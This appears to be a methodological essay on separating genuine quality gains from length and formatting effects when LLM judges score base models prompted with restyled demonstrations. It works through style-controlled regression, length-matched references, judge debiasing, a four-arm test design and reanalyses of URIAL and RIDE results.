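In a restyling experiment, the two competitors are the base model with plain demonstrations and the same model with restyled demonstrations. Their strengths are $\beta_P$ and $\beta_R$, and $\beta_R-\beta_P$ is the gain that remains after style control. This difference is the effect at fixed style, measured in log-odds, where "style" covers only the features in the regression.

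Suppose raters compare the two versions directly and prefer the restyled answer in 70% of 1,000 votes, a total difference of 0.847 in log-odds. Suppose also that the restyled answers are ahead on all four features by the invented amounts below, and that the raters have the same preferences as Arena's voters did in 2024. For simplicity, assume every comparison has these average gaps.

| Feature | Gap, restyled minus plain | Coefficient | Contribution |
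|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.5 | 0.249 | 0.374 |
| Lists | 1.2 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Headings | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Bold | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| All four | | | 0.449 |

The remaining difference is

$$\beta_R-\beta_P = 0.847 - 0.449 = 0.398, \qquad \text{logistic}(0.398) \approx 59.8\%.$$

The restyled version's win rate falls from 20 points above 50% to 9.8 points above, so about half of the gain remains. Arena's length-only coefficient would give a controlled win rate of 61%, and its markdown-only coefficients would give 65%.

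The result depends heavily on the rater. If an LLM judge also preferred the restyled answers 70% of the time but had a coefficient of 0.4 for lists, with the others unchanged, the style terms would contribute 0.892. That is slightly more than the whole difference in log-odds, so the controlled win rate would be 49%.

### Why two versions are not enough

This calculation used coefficients from another source. If the only data are votes between the plain and restyled versions, the regression has to estimate both the coefficients and the remaining difference from the same comparisons. Restyling changes length, lists, headings and bold text together, so the restyled answer has more of all four in nearly every comparison, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

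In the extreme case, every pair of answers has exactly the gaps in the table. The model then predicts that the restyled version wins 70% of the time under any of three splits: a remaining difference of 0.398 plus a style contribution of 0.449, a remaining difference of 0.847 with no style contribution, or a style contribution of 0.847 with no remaining difference. After controlling for style, the win rates are 60%, 70% and 50% respectively. All three splits fit the votes equally well, and collecting more votes wouldn't show which is right.

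Markdown can easily produce this extreme case. If the plain version never uses headings and the restyled version always does, the ratio for headings is 1 in every comparison, however many headings there are. The headings column then carries the same information as the column that records which answer is restyled. Some software will report an error or drop a column. A regularised regression will return estimates, but the penalty will determine how the effect is split between the two columns, as it can with AlpacaEval's length term.

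Lengths vary more, so the regression has some variation to use, though often little. In an ordinary linear regression, the margin of error on the treatment effect grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ measures how well the other variables predict the treatment. The same factor is roughly right here. With 1,000 votes and a 70% win rate, the margin is about ±0.14 without style terms. If the style features predict which answer is restyled with an $R^2$ of 0.95, it grows to about ±0.60. The remaining difference of 0.398 could then mean a controlled win rate anywhere from 45% to 73%. A finding that the restyling effect is "not significant after style control" might mean only that the experiment couldn't separate that effect from those of the style features.

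Even when the gaps vary a lot, style is not randomly assigned in the votes, so the style coefficients, like AlpacaEval's length coefficient, can include the effect of real quality. For example, LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials of length and markdown for this reason.

### Adding models whose style varies independently

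Including other models in the regression remedies the collinearity. All the competitors share the style coefficients, so comparisons between the other models can show how much length and lists affect the rater's votes when restyling isn't involved. The comparisons between the plain and restyled versions are then needed only to estimate the remaining difference.

The extra models should include some that write long answers with little markdown and some that write short answers with a lot of it. If long answers are always heavily formatted and short ones always plain, there is no way to tell whether raters respond to length or to markdown. This matters less if restyling changes length and markdown in about the same proportions as they vary across the models, because the correction only needs their combined effect. It matters a great deal if restyling mostly adds headings while the other models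 differ mostly in length.

Suppose we estimate the combined style contribution from votes on eight other models and get 0.449 ± 0.10. If that estimate is independent of the votes on restyling, the remaining difference is 0.398 ± 0.17, which corresponds to a controlled win rate between 56% and 64%. With this estimate, the 1,000 votes on restyling support a moderate gain, whereas before they could rule out almost nothing.

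The same judge should assess the extra models on the same prompts, with the same instructions. LMArena has released Arena-Rank, the software behind its leaderboards, with an example of style control that a researcher could adapt. If the raters are people, public votes may also help. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduces 140,000 conversations with votes and counts of tokens and markdown, and reports that the style coefficients have been fairly stable over time. But Arena's voters wrote their own prompts and mostly saw answers from finished chat models, so their coefficients may not suit a base model's answers.

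Adding models doesn't make the style coefficients causal. If the extra models' longer answers contain more useful information, the length coefficient includes the value of that information, and using it to adjust restyled answers that are long because of padding would over-correct for length. The reverse could happen with the 2026 judges that penalise padding, if the extra models' longer answers are mostly padding and the restyled ones are not. A partial solution is to use a single extra model and randomly assign it instructions to write briefly or at length, with or without markdown. This separates length and layout from the model's ability, although longer answers can still contain more information.

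A researcher can check how much the result depends on these choices by fitting the regression with length only, with markdown only and with both, and by leaving out the extra models one at a time. If the remaining difference ranges from near zero to nearly the full gain, the data don't support a single figure for it, and the researcher should report the whole range.

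## Making the answers comparable before they are judged

A regression has to estimate the effects of length and markdown from answers that happen to differ in both, and plain and restyled answers may overlap too little in these features for that to work. The alternative is to make the answers more alike before the judge sees them, or to change how the judge works. These controls need no style coefficients, but most also change something else, such as an answer's content or the strength of the answer it is compared with.

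### Stripping the markdown

The simplest control deletes the formatting marks and keeps the words. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) applies rules for this in a fixed order. They replace images with their descriptions, then links with their text, then code blocks with the code inside them, then bold text with the same words unbolded. The order matters because the markup for an image contains the markup for a link, so a script that handled links first would leave a stray exclamation mark. The rules leave lone asterisks in place because some are multiplication signs.

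The researchers cleaned the answers only to count their characters. Two newer Qwen models wrote structured documents in about 63% of trials, while two older ones almost always wrote plain paragraphs, so raw character counts overstated how much content the newer models' answers contained. A restyling study should make the same correction when it reports length.

Showing the cleaned text to a judge is riskier. The restyled answer about the snake plant would still make sense without its numbers, but a table or a ten-step recipe might not, and the judge could penalise the restyled answer for damage that the cleaning caused. Cleaning also leaves the friendly opening and the extra length in place. A language model could instead rewrite both sets of answers as ordinary prose. The result reads better, but the rewriting requires an extra call per answer and can change the content.

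One safeguard is to judge the answers twice, once with all of them converted to prose and once with all of them converted to markdown. If the gain from restyling is about the same both times, the judge's bias towards markdown probably didn't produce it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik recommends normalising the format or telling the judge to ignore it, but did not test either.

### Matching the length of the reference answer

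AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from AlpacaEval, compares each tested answer, unedited, with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. A 450-word answer, for example, is compared with the reference from the 400–600 range.

Hu and colleagues used these references to repeat their comparison of human raters and GPT-4. The table shows the results alongside AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates for the same answers.

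| GPT-4's answers | Length-controlled (%) | Matched reference, people (%) | Matched reference, GPT-4 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The judge's win rates were 3.5 to 5.2 points above people's with the ordinary reference. With matched references, they differed by at most about a point, including when Llama 3 70B or Qwen 1.5 72B wrote the answers.

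Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after judging is unreliable, because the length-controlled win rates differed from people's choices by 7 to 24 points. But those people were comparing answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled win rate predicts the result for answers of equal length. When the reference answers were matched in length, it differed from people's choices by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. These errors are still larger than AdapAlpaca's, but by much less than Hu and colleagues claim.

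They also tested a change that resembles restyling, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the answers of the open Tülu 2 models by about 80 words. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published win rates.

| Model size | Gain, ordinary reference (points) | Gain, matched reference (points) | Share left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
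|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% | 67% |

All the win rates were below 18%, where percentage points overstate how much of a gain remains, so log-odds are the better measure. In log-odds, a third to almost half of the improvement disappeared when the references matched the answers in length.

For restyled demonstrations, 200-word ranges are rather coarse. If restyling lengthens an answer from 190 to 210 words, the average length of the reference answers it is compared with jumps from 146 words to 355. The judge also prefers the longer references, so the comparison becomes harder for the restyled answer to win. Lengths can also differ widely within a range. An 87-word answer is compared with references that are on average more than 50% longer. Narrower ranges would reduce both problems but require more reference answers.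 Hu and colleagues add that forcing an answer into a set length may change its quality.

### Asking for a set length

A reader often can't tell from a question alone how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information on the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Its benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, therefore begins each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts with an instruction to answer within a set number of words.

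The word limit is the length of the shortest of three answers to the original prompt, from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. That shortest answer is also the reference. A tested answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with the reference. The judge sees the original prompt without the limit, so it doesn't have to count words.

The final column here divides each win rate by the share of answers that kept to the limit.

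| Model | Over the limit (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3 | 29.2 | 58 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2 | 38.5 | 43 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 62.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 71.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Llama 3 70B Instruct beat GPT-4 Turbo overall because it broke the limit less often. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo did better, although the two models kept to the limit on different prompts. A win rate from this benchmark therefore combines answer quality with how often a model keeps to the limit, and researchers should report the two separately.

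Base models have serious trouble following a word limit. The Llama 3 8B base model's answers averaged 1,935 words when it had no demonstrations to show it where an answer ends. A restyling experiment should go better because it supplies demonstrations, but the researcher can't assume that the model will follow a word limit. If restyled demonstrations only taught it to stop in time, the win rate could rise sharply without any improvement in the writing.

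Generating several answers and keeping those of suitable length is more dependable than telling the model how long to write. To limit verbosity bias in a study of AI debate, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) generated three candidates for every answer and kept those within a word range. When too few qualified, it cut overlong ones to fit and marked the cut. This method requires generating three times as many answers, and it favours whatever the model can express briefly. Truncation should be a last resort because it may remove an answer's most useful step.

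### Changing how the judge decides

The remaining controls leave the answers as they are. Soumik compared several ways of running a judge, including these four:

- a rubric with five criteria, each marked from 1 to 5;
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict;
- a position swap, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders and a disagreement becomes a tie;
- a combination of all three.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced markdown bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. At those scores, markdown would still win 80% of same-content comparisons with Gemini and about 75% with Claude. Neither reduction is larger than the margin of error on each score, which is about 0.2 with 50 pairs. The combined strategy left Gemini at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73.

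No strategy reduced length bias across all the judges. Step-by-step reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's length score at +0.40 and moved the other four judges towards longer answers. Better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has become less biased. The combined strategy raised Llama 3.3-70B's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 65.0% to 69.5%, but it also raised the model's length score from +0.44 to +0.56.

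Position swapping lowered all five judges' accuracy on LLMBar, by between 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 11.1 points (GPT-4o). LLMBar is a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule. Every pair has a right answer, so a judge that picks it in only one order gets a tie, which counts as wrong. Averaging the two verdicts instead would give half credit and still cancel any preference for the first slot, so the drop is not a reason to stop judging both orders.

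Simply warning the judge seems to achieve little. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that described the bias in advance, and a "self-debiasing" procedure in which the judge critiques its first verdict for that bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge and test | Ordinary prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-critique (%) |
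|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

The warning lowered accuracy slightly in five of the six cases. With 500 pairs per test, the changes amount to two to six verdicts, so they are consistent with no effect. Self-critique helped in all six, most for Gemma on length. For length, it worked better when the prompt named the bias. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only about "any systematic bias", its accuracy was 94.8%, barely above its accuracy with the ordinary prompt.

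These pairs come from maths problems with a right answer, so a judge can ignore the layout and check the maths. A judge can rarely do this with restyled answers. In the formatting test, only the wrong answer had the attractive layout, so a judge biased against formatting would also score well. Self-critique needs extra passes for every verdict. A researcher should first test it on pairs with the same content, where overcorrection would show up as a preference for prose.

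Retraining the judge carries the same risk. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature. Across the twelve biases in their benchmark, the share of correct verdicts that such features overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those pairs. But the retrained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and on 77.4% once the features had been added to the worse answers and removed from the better ones. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both, so this one may have learned to count them against an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection in reward models, where attempts to reduce length bias could make concise wrong answers score higher than correct ones. With such a judge, a restyled model could lose credit for useful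 detail.

### A test with four arms

Since every control has side effects, I would build the comparison into the experiment and not rely on any single correction. What follows is a constructed example with invented scores. A base model answers the same questions under four conditions, or arms, with the same system prompt throughout:

- *Original*: the demonstrations have their plain answers.
- *Restyled*: the demonstrations have restyled answers, and the model writes as much as it likes.
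- *Restyled, short*: the demonstrations have restyled answers, but the researcher holds each new answer to the length of the original arm's answer to that question.
- *Reformatted*: the researcher takes the original arm's answers and adds headings, bullets and bold text without changing the content.

For the short arm, the researcher can sample several answers and keep one within 10% of the target length. Shortening the demonstrations instead would be easier, but it would change the treatment being tested. For the reformatted arm, a language model can add the markdown. The researcher can then strip it out and check that the remaining words match the original answer exactly. Headings that add words would fail this check, so the reformatted answers would mostly have bold phrases and bullets.

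A judge then marks every answer out of ten:

| Arm | Mean words | Markdown elements per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Restyled | 200 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Restyled, short | 90 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Reformatted | 90 | 5 | 5.4 |

The differences between the arms answer separate questions:

| Difference | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled minus original | 2.0 | Total effect of restyling |
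| Restyled, short minus original | 0.8 | Gain at the original length, including credit for layout and tone |
| Reformatted minus original | 0.4 | The judge's response to layout alone |
| Restyled, short minus reformatted | 0.4 | Gain with length and layout roughly matched |
| Restyled minus restyled, short | 1.2 | What the judge gives for the extra length and the layout that comes with it |

Keeping the original length leaves 40% of the total gain, and matching layout as well leaves 20%. Some of that 20% could still come from a friendly tone, which none of the arms removes.

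Much of the 1.2 points for extra length may be bias if the judge rewards padding in same-content tests. If it penalises padding, as the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested did, the long answers probably score higher because of something in their content. A checklist of what the reader needs can show which is true better than another regression.

The short arm may also understate what restyling does. A model that has learned to write five numbered points can't fit them all into 90 words, and its best short answers may come from easier questions. The researcher should report how often the model missed the target length and compare the arms on the same questions, including those where it missed.

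### How many comparisons the test needs

With small differences like these, it helps to have the judge compare two arms directly. Suppose the restyled short answers would win 55% of decisive comparisons, meaning those without a tie, against the reformatted ones. The number needed to distinguish 55% from an even split is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.55-0.50)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.0025} = 784.$$

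The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a true 55% win rate four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when both sides are equally likely to win. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, the researcher needs 980 in all. Detecting a 52% win rate would take 4,900 decisive comparisons.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of power analysis to check whether a benchmark can test the hypothesis. With one comparison per prompt and no ties, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough to detect a 55% win rate. The smallest detectable win rate is about 56% with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and about 66% with MT-Bench's 80 questions.

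Using the same questions in every arm allows a paired analysis, which makes better use of a given sample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than comparing averages. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones. When one question produces several answers or verdicts, the paper's remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping each question's answers and verdicts together.

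*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual normal approximation for confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, which rules it out for MT-Bench. One alternative for a win rate is the Wilson interval, which Zhou and colleagues used for their bias rates.

The researcher should also choose the main comparison in advance, since testing five differences makes a false positive more likely than testing one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For a claim about better content, the natural choice is to compare the short restyled arm with the reformatted one.

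### What to report

Readers need enough detail to work out which effect a published gain represents. At a minimum, that means:

- the raw gain and the gain under each control, with the length and layout at which each one holds;
- the mean length of the answers in every arm, counted after stripping the markdown;
- the number of headings, list items and bold phrases per answer;
- the share of answers that missed the target length, and what the researcher did with them;
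- the judge's exact version and prompt, with its results on same-content pairs;
- wins, losses and ties for each comparison, with 95% intervals that treat the question as the unit.

Publishing the answers as well takes almost no extra work, and it lets someone else judge all four arms again after the provider retires the original judge model.

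## What survives for restyled demonstrations

The best-known experiments on restyled demonstrations used few of these controls, so readers have to use the reported scores and answer lengths to estimate how much of the gain survives. Lin and colleagues evaluated URIAL, and Hua and colleagues evaluated RIDE, using an LLM judge's scores without adjusting for length or formatting. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, added more demonstrations to URIAL and reported length-controlled win rates. The gain from replacing plain demonstrations with restyled ones looks too large for length alone to explain, but the gain from switching between restyled sets is often small, and length could account for much of it.

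### URIAL against plain demonstrations

Lin and colleagues tested plain demonstrations on only one base model, Llama-2-7b. The table gives the judges' marks out of five.

| Prompt | Words | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 162 | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain demonstrations | 87 | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
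| Retrieved demonstrations | 157 | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three demonstrations | 200 | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 179 | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 3.68 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.37 |

With three demonstrations, URIAL scored 1.15 points higher on average than plain demonstrations. A third of that gain came from safety and probably had little to do with length, because URIAL's prompt includes an example of a polite refusal and rules that allow the model to refuse. Depth and engagement together accounted for 38% of the gain, and helpfulness, clarity and factuality for the remaining 29%.

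Part of the 1.21-point rise in depth comes from the extra detail that the depth score is meant to reward. The 0.60-point rise in factuality is harder to attribute to length, since GPT-4's instructions for scoring factuality mention only accuracy. It could still be a halo effect, in which GPT-4 gives an answer higher scores for everything because it looks thorough.

Length alone wasn't enough to earn good marks. With no demonstrations, the model wrote nearly twice as many words as it did with plain demonstrations, but its average score was lower and its depth score was almost the same.

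The retrieved demonstrations allow a comparison between answers of more similar length. For each test question, Lin and colleagues looked up similar questions in a collection of 800,000 and used them, with their answers, as demonstrations. URIAL with eight demonstrations produced answers only 14% longer than the retrieved demonstrations did. Excluding safety, its scores averaged 0.22 points higher. More than half of that difference came from engagement, which was 0.59 points higher, compared with 0.09 for factuality and 0.06 for depth. So when the other demonstrations also lead to fairly long answers, most of what URIAL adds seems to be tone. The comparison is rough because the retrieved examples differed from URIAL's in content and came without its system prompt.

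URIAL's system prompt, a set of written rules, may not matter much outside safety. Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 with and without the rules and found little difference on MT-Bench, which does not test refusals.

### Gains without longer answers

The results for the larger Llama-2-70b are better evidence that something other than length is involved. Adding a single URIAL demonstration to a prompt that had none raised its score on the five marks other than safety by 0.87, from 3.70 to 4.57. Average length can't explain that gain, because the answers became 7% shorter, going from 167 words to 155 on average. Factuality rose from 3.78 to 4.54.

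However, this is the effect of adding both a restyled demonstration and a system prompt. A plain demonstration might have produced much of the same improvement by showing the model where an answer should stop. Lin and colleagues did not test plain demonstrations on this model, so the share of the improvement due to restyling is unknown.

None of these comparisons controls for formatting either. One published example suggests that GPT-4 could be too generous to a list. A user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, and Llama-2-70b with URIAL replied with ten numbered ideas. The last five are nearly the same sentence, in which the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, witness, suspect, red herring or minor character. GPT-4 gave the answer full marks on all five qualities, including depth, and praised its variety. A single case can't show how often this happened,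 but a count of the distinct ideas would have lowered the score.

### URIAL's human comparison

Lin and colleagues also asked people to compare URIAL's answers to 100 of the questions with answers from versions of the same base models that the models' developers had fine-tuned as assistants. The annotators never saw answers from plain demonstrations.

| Base model | URIAL better (%) | Fine-tuned model better (%) | Same (%) | URIAL's words | Fine-tuned model's words |
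|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 20.0 | 8.9 | 71.1 | 186 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70b | 16.5 | 8.4 | 75.1 | 171 | 258 |

(The word counts are averages over the whole benchmark, not just these 100 questions.)

If ties count as half a win, URIAL's win rates are about 56% on Mistral and 54% on Llama-2. Its lead is 11.1 ± 10.3 points on Mistral and 8.1 ± 9.7 points on Llama-2, with margins calculated by treating the 100 questions as the sample. Only the Mistral lead is distinguishable from zero, and only barely.

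The Llama-2 result is still useful because URIAL's answers were a third shorter than the fine-tuned model's. A preference for longer answers would have counted against URIAL, but people rated it at least about as good. This supports the claim that a restyled prompt can make a base model a decent assistant. It doesn't give a human estimate of how much the restyling helped, because the annotators had no plain version to compare.

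The claim that URIAL matches fine-tuned models also hasn't held up well on other base models. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on MT-Bench for nine base models, and the fine-tuned version had the higher average score every time. URIAL scored higher on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, the two models in the human comparison.

### RIDE and the claim about length

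RIDE extends URIAL by choosing and restyling demonstrations automatically. Hua and colleagues built three sets of three demonstrations. The factual set (RIDE_f) has three informative examples in a long, friendly, three-part style. The uniform set (RIDE_fs_uni) replaces one of these with a safety example in the same style. The hybrid set (RIDE_fs_hyb) uses a refusal style for the safety example instead.

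They tested the sets on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the same qualities as in URIAL's evaluation, so the results are not win rates. The table compares each set's average score on the five qualities other than safety with URIAL's, and is ordered by the change in length.

| Base model and RIDE set | URIAL's words | RIDE's words | Change in length (%) | Change in score |
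|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, uniform | 197 | 277 | +41 | +0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, factual | 197 | 277 | +41 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid | 197 | 251 | +28 | +0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B, uniform | 239 | 265 | +11 | +0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, factual | 239 | 264 | +10 | +0.09 |
| OLMo-7B, factual | 203 | 209 | +3 | +0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, hybrid | 239 | 243 | +2 | -0.01 |
| OLMo-7B, uniform | 203 | 199 | -2 | +0.05 |
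| OLMo-7B, hybrid | 203 | 192 | -6 | +0.04 |

RIDE's answers were longer than URIAL's in seven of the nine comparisons, although Hua and colleagues conclude that RIDE improves quality "without increasing length". They argue partly from the fact that RIDE's factual set beat its uniform set on Llama-2 and Mistral with slightly shorter answers. The differences were about one word in 265 and half a word in 277, and both sets produced longer answers than URIAL. This shows that two RIDE sets can differ in quality at the same length, but not that RIDE beats URIAL at the same length.

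Hua and colleagues' best evidence comes from OLMo, where the uniform and hybrid sets gained 0.05 and 0.04 with shorter answers than URIAL's. However, RIDE's demonstrations were too long for OLMo's context window of about 2,000 tokens, so Hua and colleagues randomly removed some of the bullet points. OLMo was therefore given slightly different demonstrations from the other models.

On Llama-2, the hybrid set's answers were about as long as URIAL's, and its advantage disappeared. It scored 0.01 lower on AlpacaEval's instructions and 0.01 higher on just-eval-instruct, where the average includes safety and its answers ran 238 words against URIAL's 240. Neither difference means much. The paper doesn't give margins of error, but if the two scores for one question typically differed by about 0.8, the average over 805 questions would have a margin of about ±0.06. The OLMo gains with shorter answers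 also fall within that margin.

(Readers who look up these figures should note that the paper's abstract swaps two of them. The rise from 4.34 to 4.56 is on AlpacaEval's instructions and the rise from 4.50 to 4.60 is on just-eval-instruct.)

### Fitting a line through the nine differences

A simple regression on the nine rows gives a rough estimate of RIDE's advantage at equal length. If $w$ is the number of words by which RIDE's answers exceed URIAL's, the best-fitting line is

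$$\text{change in score} = 0.029 + 0.0019\,w.$$

The average change is 0.086, and 0.029 remains when $w$ is zero, so about a third of the advantage survives. Using the percentage change in length instead of the number of words gives nearly the same answer, 0.03. The margin on the 0.029 would be about ±0.04 even if the nine rows were independent, and they are not, because each base model appears three times against the same URIAL score.

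The larger problem is that all the big increases in length come from Mistral. Its larger gains make the line steeper, but Mistral may have gained more because it learned more from the demonstrations than the weaker models did, not because its answers were longer. Without its three rows, the remaining advantage is 0.04 and the slope falls to 0.0003 per word, so length and score are almost unrelated within the range that Llama-2 and OLMo cover.

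The choice of slope matters a lot for Mistral, whose average gain was 0.18. About 0.04 of that gain remains with the slope from all nine rows, and 0.16 remains with the slope from the other two models. The averages can't show which is closer to the truth, but a regression on the individual answers could, because it could compare long and short answers from Mistral alone.

The separate marks for the factual set give another clue about what GPT-4o rewarded:

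| Change from URIAL | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.25 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Factual | +0.07 | -0.04 | -0.02 |
| Deep | +0.48 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Engaging | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Clear | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Depth accounts for 42% of the gain on Mistral, where the answers lengthened most. Factual accuracy hardly changed there and fell slightly on the other two models. Hua and colleagues use "factuality" to mean the average of all five scores, so when they write that the factual set has the best factuality performance, they are referring to that average rather than to factual accuracy.

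The gain still has some value, since a reader who wants more detail may welcome 80 extra words from Mistral. But the evidence for an improvement at URIAL's length is weak.

### RIDE against plain demonstrations

URIAL's demonstrations are already restyled, so RIDE's lead over URIAL measures the benefit of one restyling over another. Hua and colleagues also ran Llama-2-7B with examples in their original style, and RIDE's advantage over those is much larger. On just-eval-instruct, answers averaged 225 words and scored 3.31 with the original examples, compared with 238 words and 4.16 with RIDE's hybrid set.

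The gain without safety is 0.65 points, with answers only 6% longer. Based on the slope from all nine rows, length would account for about 0.03 points of this gain. Even with a slope ten times as steep, 0.39 points would remain after accounting for length. Factual accuracy rose by 0.69 points, so the pattern differs from the one in the comparison with URIAL.

There are three reasons for caution. The two sets don't contain the same examples, since a search chose RIDE's combination and the original set took the highest-scoring individual examples. The search maximised an LLM judge's scores on 50 questions, and GPT-4o also scored the final test, so the search may have found demonstrations that suit GPT-4o. Equal average lengths can also hide differences in content, because a repetitive 225-word answer counts the same as a focused one of that length. The paper also reports no counts of lists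 or bold text.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating style. Hua and colleagues took 20 informative examples and tested each as the only demonstration, in several styles. The scores below are changes from using no demonstration.

| Style of the 20 examples | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.26 | +0.77 | +0.19 | -0.56 | +0.34 |
| Three-part | +1.19 | +1.18 | -0.42 | -1.63 | +0.74 |
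| Human tone | +1.24 | +1.25 | -0.57 | +0.75 | +0.43 |
| Lengthy | +1.60 | +1.37 | +0.42 | -1.47 | +0.24 |
| All three combined | +1.69 | +1.26 | +0.74 | +1.32 | +0.96 |

The average of these five marks rises from 0.20 with the original style to 1.19 with the combined one. The paper gives no answer lengths for this test, so it's unknown how much of the gain would remain after controlling for length. Rewriting the examples in a friendlier, human tone raised helpfulness by 0.98 over the original style but lowered depth by 0.76. Much longer answers would likely have scored higher on depth, so length probably doesn't explain the gain in helpfulness. Tone might explain it, if GPT-4o rates friendly answers as more helpful even when the content is the same.

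The choice of examples seems to matter less than the restyling. Hua and colleagues drew candidates at random, restyled them and ran the same search. The resulting hybrid set raised the six scores by an average of 1.43 over no demonstrations, compared with 1.53 for RIDE's hybrid set.

### Accuracy on questions with a right answer

A judge's bias toward long answers matters less when the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct. Hua and colleagues selected MT-Bench questions with definite answers, mostly calculations and numerical reasoning, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether each response was correct.

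| Base model | URIAL correct (%) | RIDE's factual set correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |

RIDE did better on all three models, which is the most direct evidence that its advantage over URIAL includes some better content. But the sample is very small. The percentages fit 20 questions with two turns each, or 40 answers per model, so the differences would be three, four and two answers. Pooling the models gives 42 correct answers out of 120 for RIDE and 33 for URIAL, a difference of 7.5 points. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±12 points. A paired analysis might narrow it, but the paper doesn't report how many answers went from right to wrong.

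The ordinary MT-Bench scores only partly agree. On Llama-2, RIDE's factual set raised the maths score from 1.55 to 2.35 out of ten and the reasoning score from 3.25 to 3.80. On Mistral, which had the largest gain in accuracy, neither score changed, and the coding and information extraction scores fell. Mistral's overall gain of 0.28 came from the humanities, role play, science and writing, where a judge has more scope to reward a longer or more attractive answer. Hua and colleagues did not report answer lengths for MT-Bench.

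### Adding demonstrations under length control

Zhao and colleagues tried to improve on URIAL by adding examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 polished questions and answers. They tested 100 candidates one at a time, kept the one that gave the highest first-turn score on MT-Bench, and repeated the search for a second and third example. They measured the results with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

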